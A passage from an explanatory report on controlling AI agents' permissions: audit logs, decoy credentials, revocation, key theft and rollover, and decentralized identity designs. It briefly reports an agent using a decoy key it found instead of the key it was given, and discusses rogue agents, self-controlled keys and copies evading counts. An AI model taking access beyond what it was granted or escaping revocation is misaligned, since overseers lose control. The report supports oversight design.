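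Fina said that the certificates were internal tests and that it had destroyed their private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence of misuse. It also called the discovery lucky, because most software that looks up domain names does not require certificates to be in a log. If Fina hadn't logged them, they might never have been discovered.

Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes the company's later remedy, which was to alert customers only about certificates that Cloudflare had not issued for them. Agent owners would need similar filtering, because a company with 1,000 agents at the example authority would see 48,000 renewals a day. Its monitor should match each renewal to a request from the company's own agents and raise an alarm only when there is no match.

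### What a log would reveal about users

Most websites want visitors, so publishing their names in a public log usually does little harm. But an agent's permission may identify a person, a shop and a spending limit, so a public log of permissions could show what someone was buying and when. Replacing names with fixed pseudonyms would still let a competitor see when a company's agents were working.

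Detailed records of what agents did are even more sensitive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning and personal data it retrieved, which would make the log a valuable target. The paper suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting who can read the log and limiting how long it is kept.

*Soei* (2026) examined records from one developer's work with coding agents over five months. It found 1,326 records with text that looked like passwords or keys, in 16 of 45 sessions. Agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and put them into commands. Filtering the records before storage left no matches.

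Logs can also leave out too much. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS, the draft framework for agent authorization, include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that Zhou and Zhang's assistant sent a message, but not that it went to Bob instead of Alice.

One compromise is to publish only

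H(s ‖ permission),

where s is a long random number that travels with the permission. An enforcer with both can recompute the hash and check the proof of inclusion, while an outsider learns only that someone received a permission. The random number matters because an outsider could otherwise hash likely permissions until one matched. If everyone who has s later deletes it along with the permission, the entry reveals nothing, and the tree stays intact.

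Outsiders can't look for forgeries in entries they can't read. They can only compare the number of entries with the number of permissions the authority says it issued. The enforcers should therefore report to each owner which permissions they accepted in the names of that owner's agents, and let an auditor bound by confidentiality see all the accepted permissions. If the authority sent these reports, someone who had taken it over could leave out the forgeries.

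### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone tries it. Defenders assume that honest users never use it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether this assumption holds for AI agents.

The main experiment used a mock database of records and a small language model with 4 billion parameters. A debugging page leaked the real key to the database, and the model's task was to export the records. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

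| Condition | Sessions in which the model exported records | Sessions in which the system cut the model off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page no longer exists | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only closing the leak prevented anything. The decoy just detected attempts, and it did so reliably when it was placed where the model would look for a key. In an earlier trial, another model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and went straight to the real key.

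Detection can lead to revocation quickly. In a test on Google's cloud, the system began refusing an attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy server, even though the requests carried a valid credential. It refused none of the 100 requests from a legitimate client.

In a trial with several agents on 14 November 2026, however, a legitimate agent opened the debugging page and used the decoy key it found there, even though its instructions already contained the correct key. It lost its access as a result. Ghifiardi concludes that use of a decoy is strong evidence but not proof, and favours temporary measures such as the 15-minute suspension in these tests.

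We can't estimate from one case how often honest agents would make this mistake, but even a low rate could be a problem for a large authority. If one in 1,000 of the example authority's agents tried a decoy each day, the authority would suspend 100 honest agents a day, and a single real attacker would be one alarm among 101. An attacker could also get a competitor's agent suspended by putting a decoy in a document that the agent was going to read.

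The authority could leave a decoy signing key where an intruder would expect to find the real one. Enforcers would reject and report any permission signed with the decoy. This should cause fewer false alarms, because an honest agent has no reason to sign permissions for the authority.

### Three kinds of withdrawal

What the authority should do about a false permission depends on how far the problem extends.

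| What to withdraw | Typical reason | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permission | The user cancels a purchase | The enforcers that could accept it | The purchase may go through before the notice arrives |
| One agent and its descendants | The agent is misbehaving, or its job has ended | Every enforcer that deals with any of them, including at other companies | Honest agents may stop, or rogue ones may continue |
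| Trust in the authority's key | Someone has stolen or misused it | Every enforcer | Every genuine permission signed with the key stops working too |

For a single permission that has only minutes left, it may be enough to let it expire. The other two withdrawals need more preparation.

### VERA and shared agents

Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate work to a booking agent, which delegates payment to a fourth agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, cancelling everything below that link would also stop the booking agent's work for the billing agent.

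Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose its authority only if every chain of delegations leading to it used the withdrawn link. Let G be the whole network of delegations, e the link to remove and reach(G) the set of agents that a valid chain connects to a trusted starting point. The agents that should stop are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning those in the first set but not in the second. In the example this set is empty, so the booking and payment agents continue.

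When several links are withdrawn at once, software needs to calculate their combined effect. If the scheduling and billing agents both withdraw, the booking and payment agents should stop. Software that checked each withdrawal separately would stop neither, because each time it would find that the other link still supported them. In about 21% of almost 40,000 simulated withdrawals of two to four links, checking separately left at least one agent running that should have stopped.

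Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, and simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link. Cancelling everything below the link gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. Cancelling only agents registered with the same organization was right in 49.0%, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organization. VERA was right every time because its rule defined the right answer. The workflows were controlled tests, so the percentages don't show how often these errors occur in real systems.

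An enforcer can check VERA's answer without asking a central authority. Each organization signs a list of the delegations its agents have accepted, so whoever announces a withdrawal can't hide a link that still supports an agent. The prototype rejected all 500 withdrawals from unauthorized signers and all 260 with missing links. Checking the proof for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second, but an enforcer would do this only when a withdrawal arrived, not at every action.

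VERA's rule suits a delegation that has simply ended, but it could be dangerous if the scheduling agent turned out to be malicious. That agent might already have manipulated the booking agent, which would keep running because of the billing agent's delegation. It would be safer to suspend each agent that had taken instructions from the malicious one until someone had examined it. Copies of a malicious agent should be stopped even if others have delegated work to them, as happens with Zhu and Wang's ledger.

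VERA also leaves open how notice of a withdrawal reaches the enforcers.

### A receipt doesn't mean the agent has stopped

An authority may send a revocation notice, receive confirmation and reasonably think that it has cut off the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages to show why this can be wrong:

1. The authority records the revocation.
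2. It queues a signed notice.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. That server checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that the server supplies starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

The researchers tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 cloud machines. Two receiving servers each supplied four gateways, which acted as the enforcers in this test. The researchers then blocked one server's connection to its gateways. That server acknowledged and stored every notice, but its gateways never received the revocation and let through 112 of the 225 test calls. All 112 changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a separate set of machines.

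The 50% failure rate results from the test's design, which cut off one of the two servers, and doesn't measure how often such faults happen. But the test does show that the receiving server's acknowledgement isn't enough to tell whether a revocation succeeded or failed.

Liu and colleagues also tested this with a working agent on ten tasks involving files and databases. When the gateways received the revocation, the agent attempted 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the revocation reached the receiving server but not the gateways, the agent made 344 calls, which produced 145 changes. Even a few minutes' delay in enforcing a revocation can matter, because the agent keeps working while its calls are accepted.

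Sending the notice by more than one route helps. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, a fault blocked a fifth of the direct notices. Gateways that checked a log at intervals let through an average of about 51 forbidden calls each. The average fell below one when gateways received direct notices and could also get missing ones from each other. But when half the direct notices failed, this combined method exceeded the researchers' limit on messages.

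The example authority should therefore treat a revocation as complete only when every enforcer has returned a signed receipt and rejected a test permission. This check covers only the enforcers on the authority's list, so a shop that nobody registered could still accept the old permissions.

### The cost of a slow replacement

Suppose a thief steals the example authority's signing key, the authority takes 24 hours to detect the theft, and replacing the key at every enforcer takes another 6. If the enforcers apply the $100 cap with a shared tally, the thief can take up to

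(24 + 6) hours × $10 million = $300 million.

Shorter permissions would not lower this figure, since the thief can keep signing new ones.

| Time to detect the theft | Time to replace the key everywhere | Most the thief can take |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | $300 million |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | $250 million |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | $70 million |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | $20 million |

In this example, faster detection helps much more than faster replacement, so a log that owners actually monitor should probably come before a quicker way to distribute keys.

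Even after the key has been replaced at most enforcers, the thief can spend every agent's full $100 an hour at a single shop that still accepts the old key, if that shop has enough to sell. The authority should prioritize the enforcers through which the most money can leave, and ask payment processors to block any that don't respond.

### Why certificate authorities miss their deadlines

Revoking many certificates at once can cause more immediate harm than leaving them in place. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, found that a software bug had caused it to skip some checks on whether domain owners allowed it to issue certificates. The bug affected about 3 million certificates, and industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million, nearly all of which website owners had already replaced. It left more than a million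 in place because revoking them would have disrupted working websites. These could remain valid for at most 90 days, which made the decision easier to defend.

In July 2024, DigiCert had only 24 hours to revoke about 83,000 certificates because it had left an underscore out of the records that some customers used to prove they controlled their domains. Alegeus, which handles health-benefit payments, obtained a temporary court order that stopped DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert also gave some other customers, including operators of critical services, several more days.

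Neither authority was dealing with a stolen key, and the risk from the faulty certificates was probably low. But an authority for agents would face the same pressure after a real theft. A hospital whose agents were about to stop might well ask a court to intervene. Customers would have less reason to go to court if their agents could switch to a new key automatically. The enforcers should also be free to reject a key on their own, so that a court order against the authority alone couldn't keep a stolen key in use.

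Browser makers can avoid sudden disruption by rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date. Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting website certificates issued after November 2024 by Entrust, another certificate authority, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Cloudflare reported that Entrust arranged to keep supplying customers through the certificate authority SSL.com.

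Chrome applied its cut-off using timestamps from public logs, so Entrust could not have evaded it by backdating certificates as WoSign did. An authority for agents could use the same method after misconduct, and the last permission issued before the cut-off would expire within an hour instead of a year or more. A cut-off date is less suitable after a theft, because permissions forged before that date would keep working until they expired.

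### Changing the internet's root key

The domain name system also has a root key. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many of them check signatures on the answers. The chain of signatures ends at the root key, and each resolver that checks them keeps a copy of the key's public half. A resolver without the right key will reject genuine answers, which can cut its users off from most of the internet.

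ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, first used a root key in 2010 and planned to replace it on 11 October 2017. It postponed the change because of confusing signals from the root servers, according to ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018). ICANN replaced the key after a year of investigation and consultation. Its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports minimal disruption, far below the level that would have made ICANN return to the old key.

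The next change took longer to prepare but went ahead on schedule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Staff generate the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the domain name system |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically can start to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key |

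Resolvers wait 30 days before trusting a new key, which gives the owner time to notice if a thief has used the old key to introduce a false one. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that the work was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

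*Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024), from IANA, the ICANN department that manages the key, planned a standby period of nearly two years. An agent authority could have its standby key ready much sooner, because it could contact its enforcers much more easily than ICANN can contact the operators of every resolver. If no key were already on standby when a theft occurred, a 30-day wait could cost $7.2 billion at the example authority's ceiling of $10 million an hour.

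A 95% adoption rate would also be too low for the example authority. The 5% of enforcers without the new key would refuse every agent after the change, and if they still accepted the old key, a thief could keep using it with them.

### A replacement drill

Slides for SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a talk to network operators in South Asia, point out that planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement. A planned replacement can also serve as practice for an emergency. The example authority could run this drill every three months:

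1. Prepare. List every enforcer, install the standby public key at each one, and confirm that a test permission signed with the standby key works there.
2. Plant a forgery. Someone outside the monitoring team signs a permission for a test agent with the current key, adds it to the log but leaves it out of the authority's own records. The permission has a spending cap of zero. The time until someone reports it is the detection time.
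3. Declare the key stolen. Do this at an inconvenient hour, and include the time it takes to find the people who can authorize the change and reach any offline key they need.
4. Activate the standby key. Agents request new permissions at random times over ten minutes, to avoid a rush.
5. Remove the old key. Each enforcer returns a signed receipt that names the key it has stopped accepting.
6. Test the result from outside. Present every enforcer with one permission signed with the old key, which it should refuse, and one signed with the new key, which it should accept. Restart a few enforcers and try again, in case they reload an old list of keys.
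7. Destroy the old key and install the next standby, so that nobody can return to the old key after the drill.

The first drills should use one customer's agents and a key that signs only for them, because a mistake with the main key could stop all 100,000 agents. The authority should also decide in advance whether to remove a stolen key before the agents have finished switching keys.

The authority can calculate its own value of T by adding the detection time to the time until the last enforcer passes the test in step 6. If 19 of 20 enforcers finish in ten minutes and the last takes six hours, the replacement time is six hours, and the authority should speed up that last enforcer first.

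## Doing without a central issuer

A signing key is hard to replace because every agent and enforcer depends on it. Some designs avoid this problem by having no common issuer. Agents create their own names, and each service decides which agents to accept. This leaves no master key to steal, but it may also leave nobody able to stop an agent everywhere.

### Names made from keys

An agent can create an identity without asking anyone. It generates a private key and uses the matching public key, or a hash of it, as its name. To prove it owns the name, it signs a random number chosen by whoever is checking.

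This proves only that the agent has the key, not who owns the agent or what it is allowed to do. If the agent loses the key, it loses the name, and if a thief copies the key, nobody can issue a replacement under the same name. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that copies of an agent can share a key, and that a service can't tell them apart unless secure hardware ties the key to one machine.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

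A service can issue permissions for its own resources and let agents pass them on. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a permission that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose a shop with a secret key K lets an agent place orders under two conditions:

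s₀ = HMAC(K, permission number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $50")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 3 p.m.")

The agent receives the permission number, the conditions and s₂. To give a sub-agent a narrower permission, it adds the condition "shoes only", computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "shoes only") and hands over s₃ instead of s₂. The sub-agent can add more conditions but can't remove any, because it can't compute s₂ from s₃. The shop recomputes the chain from K and checks every condition.

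Macaroons take so little computation that each can be set to last only seconds. In tests by Birgisson and colleagues, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. But checking a macaroon requires K, which also lets the holder forge one. If the example authority gave K to 20 shops, an employee at any of them could forge permissions for the other 19. Macaroons therefore work best when a service checks only permissions it issued itself. Madden (2024) points out in the talk *Macaroons* that they also lack a formal standard.

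Biscuit, an Eclipse Foundation project, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs a first block of data that lists the agent's rights and contains a public key for the next block. The agent uses the matching private key once, to sign a block that adds conditions and contains another public key. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain of blocks, but it can't forge a permission. In the documentation's example, a token with rights to three files is 249 bytes, and it grows to 385 bytes when it is narrowed to reading one file.

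This could greatly reduce the example authority's work. If each of its 100,000 agents started ten sub-agents and the authority renewed every permission itself, it would need to sign about 611 permissions a second instead of 56. With Biscuit, the agents could narrow their own permissions for their sub-agents. However, the sub-agents' spending caps would add up, as they can when an agent forks, so the enforcers would have to keep a single tally for all tokens with the same first block.

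Neither design removes the need for revocation records. In Biscuit, each block's signature serves as its revocation identifier. A service can therefore refuse one narrowed token or, by listing the first block's identifier, everything derived from that block. A macaroon can require its holder to show a fresh statement from a revocation service, and one statement can cover hundreds of macaroons. This allows prompt revocation, but if the revocation service goes down, all those macaroons stop working.

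### AgentDID: keys on a shared ledger

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores agents' public keys on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The owner creates two keys for each agent, a working key that the agent signs with and an administrative key that the owner uses to change the ledger entry. If someone steals the working key, the owner can replace it without changing the agent's name.

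The ledger entry doesn't show what the agent can do. For that, outside issuers test the agent's model and tools and sign credentials describing them. A service then checks the agent as follows:

1. It sends the agent a random number.
2. The agent signs the number together with its credentials.
3. The service looks up the agent's and issuers' keys on the ledger, checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that the issuers are on its own list of trusted issuers.
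4. The service sets a small task to see whether the agent's tools are working, and compares hashes to confirm that both sides have the same record of their conversation.

Xu and colleagues registered 100 agents on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Each registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, roughly half of it for ledger lookups and signature checks. With 50 pairs of agents running at once, the most they tried, the system completed 3.25 checks a second. These checks may be acceptable before two agents start a long job together, but they're too slow to repeat before every action.

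The security proof assumes that owners and issuers are honest. If most services trusted the same issuer, anyone who stole its key could give false credentials to any agent. The design has no procedure for revoking a credential early. A service could stop trusting the issuer, but that would shut out all the issuer's other customers. An owner can remove a stolen working key from the ledger, but the prototype stores copies of ledger entries, so a service might accept the key until it refreshes its copy.

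### NostrAgent: records on relays

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) uses Nostr, a network of servers called relays that store and forward signed messages. A relay can withhold a message but can't forge one. An agent's identity, the permissions it passes on and its recommendations of other agents are signed messages that anyone can check.

Each identity message includes a hash of the agent's next public key. If a thief steals the current key, the owner publishes the next one, and services accept it because it matches the hash. The thief can't produce another key that matches. The old key keeps working for an hour by default while services learn of the change, and the owner has to reissue any permissions signed with it. If a thief gets both keys, the owner can't recover the identity.

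To revoke a permission, the owner publishes a new version of it marked "revoked". A service that reads this version refuses the agent and any sub-agents that depend on the permission.

Larsen and Moghaddam tested the design on three relays on their own equipment. Replacing a key took a median of 236 milliseconds, and a revocation reached all three relays in 337 milliseconds. Checking a chain of four permissions took 0.06 milliseconds. The prototype passed tests for 17 of the 19 failures they considered. They used a calculation to estimate the risk of one of the other two, the loss of data from every relay.

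One problem was left unsolved. Relays don't compare records, so someone with an agent's key can send conflicting versions of a message to different relays without being detected. More generally, a service will keep accepting a revoked agent if none of the relays it checks has the latest revocation. Checking more relays helps if at least one of them has it. KERI, another identity system, uses witnesses to catch conflicting messages, but the owner then depends on them.

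The speeds are also weak evidence of performance on the open internet. When Larsen and Moghaddam tried five public relays, three accepted the messages and two were unreachable. The 0.06-millisecond check is fast partly because the service uses messages it already has, so it won't detect a revocation until it fetches new ones.

### Who keeps control

| Design | Who can stop an agent | Who can replace a lost key | Who can keep a newcomer out |
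|---|---|---|---|
| A key used as a name | each service, for itself | nobody | each service, for itself |
| Macaroons | the service that issued the permission, or a revocation service it requires | the service, by issuing a new permission | the service |
| Biscuit | each service, using a revocation list, or the issuer, by not renewing | the issuer, by issuing a new token | the issuer |
| AgentDID | the owner, by removing the working key, or each service | the owner, with the administrative key | issuers that a service trusts, or the service |
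| NostrAgent | the owner, by publishing a revocation, or each service | the owner, with the next key | each service, or relays that withhold the newcomer's messages |

The last two designs offer no quick way to stop an agent at every service if its owner refuses to act, such as when the owner is the attacker or the agent created its own identity. An agent that controls its own administrative key could also replace any key that someone else blocked.

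A system without a central issuer can still have single points of failure in its infrastructure. If a group of companies runs its own ledger instead of using a public one, the ledger's administrators could leave out a newcomer's registration or an owner's key change. On a public ledger, a small service may rely on another company to look up entries, and that company could give false answers.

Relays can become concentrated too. Larsen and Moghaddam calculate that if three relays are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, the chance that a message stored on all three is unavailable is one in a million. That figure doesn't hold if all three run in the same data centre. If most services use one popular relay, its operator can hide a revocation from all of them.

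Shared software can also cause many agents to fail at once. AgentDID's prototype uses a standard program to read ledger entries, and NostrAgent's prototype relies on shared libraries for its signatures. A flaw like ROCA in a widely used library could expose the keys of thousands of agents that have no issuer in common.

### When identities are cheap

A central register can limit how many agents one party has, as SAGA does by allowing one account per person. Without such a limit, one person can create thousands of identities and pass them off as independent agents, which makes spending caps on each identity much less effective. Registering 1,000 identities with AgentDID would cost about $880, and if each could spend $100 an hour of someone else's money, together they could spend $100,000 an hour.

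NostrAgent tries to judge newcomers by recommendations. A service chooses some agents to trust and follows chains of recommendations from them. It combines the chains with the formula

trust = 1 − ∏(1 − 0.5^ℓ × w),

where ∏ means multiplying the results for all the chains, ℓ is the number of recommendations in a chain, and w is the product of the confidence scores (from 0 to 1) that the agents gave. One chain of three recommendations, all at full confidence, gives a score of 0.125.

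The formula treats chains as independent evidence. Suppose an attacker fools one well-regarded agent into recommending ten fakes, and all ten recommend the attacker's main agent. That creates ten chains of three recommendations, and the score rises to

1 − 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

although one mistake is behind all of them.

Larsen and Moghaddam discourage fake identities by charging 1,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) for each identity. In their test, five fake identities reached a trust score of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis, or $5 if a bitcoin costs $100,000. Twenty reached 0.998 for $20 at the same exchange rate. Those prices might deter spam but not someone trying to steal $100.

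A larger deposit would deter more attackers, but it would also keep out honest newcomers with little money. It is safer to give an unknown agent no access to other people's money, no matter how many recommendations it has.

### Why Convergence stalled

In August 2011 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike proposed replacing the web's certificate authorities with Convergence, a system that let users choose whom to trust. A Firefox add-on asked several servers, called notaries, whether they saw the same certificate for a website from their own locations. Users chose the notaries and decided whether a majority or all of them had to agree. A dishonest notary could affect only the users who had chosen it, according to Help Net Security's *Secure replacement for the Certificate Authority System*.

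The idea had some support. Ristic (2011) wrote in *Announcing launch of two Convergence notaries* that the security company Qualys would pay for and run two of the servers, but warned of "many technological and adoption challenges".

Chrome's developers were not persuaded. In *Why not Convergence?* (ImperialViolet, 2011), the Chrome engineer Adam Langley wrote that 99.99% of Chrome's users would never change the default settings. Nearly everyone would therefore use the notaries Google picked, and Google would end up running them because Chrome would stop working if they failed. Google would then receive requests revealing which sites people visited. Langley also saw no good way to handle private company servers, which outside notaries can't reach, or Wi-Fi networks that block all traffic until the user logs in.

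Daniel Veditz of Mozilla raised similar objections in *Convergence* (2014), a mailing-list discussion. He asked who would pay for the notaries and argued that a notary that made its own judgements about certificates would become a kind of certificate authority. Another participant, Phillip Hallam-Baker, blamed the project's supporters for releasing software and expecting others to adopt it without doing the work to standardize it. The system also had a technical weakness, since an attacker who controlled a website's own connection could show every notary the same false certificate.

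Convergence's last official release came out in January 2012. A change to Firefox later broke the add-on permanently, and a notary operator quoted in F5's *Convergence Replacement Throwdown* shut down its servers. Browser makers instead worked on Certificate Transparency and on ways for a site to specify which keys browsers should accept. Both kept certificate authorities but made them easier to check.

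Agent owners will probably accept the default settings too. If a popular agent program comes with a list of trusted issuers, whoever writes that list decides which newcomers most people will accept. Banks and large shops are better placed to choose for themselves, since they have security staff and lose money when they choose badly. An auditor should find out how many enforcers have changed the default list, and treat the list's publisher as an authority over those that haven't.

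### Choosing an architecture

The table compares the basic options, assuming that the separate authorities have different owners, software and suppliers.

| Architecture | Theft | Outage | Abuse by staff | Capture | Stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | one key can forge any permission | every agent stops if it lasts long enough | one organization's staff can permit or refuse anything | one owner or government can take control | quick, if every enforcer gets the notice |
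| Several that must agree | a thief needs several keys | work continues while enough signers are available | staff need accomplices elsewhere | an outsider must control several signers | quick, once enough signers refuse |
| Several, any one of which suffices | any one key is enough | the others can take over | any one can permit, but none can block alone | the easiest target can permit anything | slow, because every authority must refuse |
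| No common issuer | usually one agent at a time | no issuer can fail, but relays or a ledger can | each owner or service controls only its own part | an outsider must control services, relays or default lists | slow, unless the owner cooperates |

Low-stakes actions, such as searching a catalogue or reading public data, usually do not require a common issuer. A service can accept a name the agent creates for itself and issue a macaroon that lasts a few minutes. If the service later blocks the agent, the agent can return under a new name, but this does little harm. The service should limit traffic in total or by network address, since an agent can easily avoid a per-name limit by changing names.

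Accepting approval from any one of several authorities makes sense when wrongly excluding an agent is worse than wrongly admitting one, such as for a basic listing in a directory of agents. It is a poor choice for payments, because an agent refused by a careful authority can apply to a careless one.

Irreversible actions need approval from several signers who check the request separately. The agent can still use its own key to prove who it is, but that key should not be enough to delete backups or send a large payment. If the enforcer must also get a fresh approval for each action, it doesn't have to rely on a revocation notice that may arrive late.

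Copying is the hardest case to decentralize, because someone has to count the copies. With self-made names, a copy can generate a new key and look like a newcomer. Zhu and Wang's population ledger can keep the count, but no single organization should control it. Several independent operators should have to agree on each new copy and its budget. If they can't agree, existing agents can keep working within their current budgets, but no agent should be able to make another copy.
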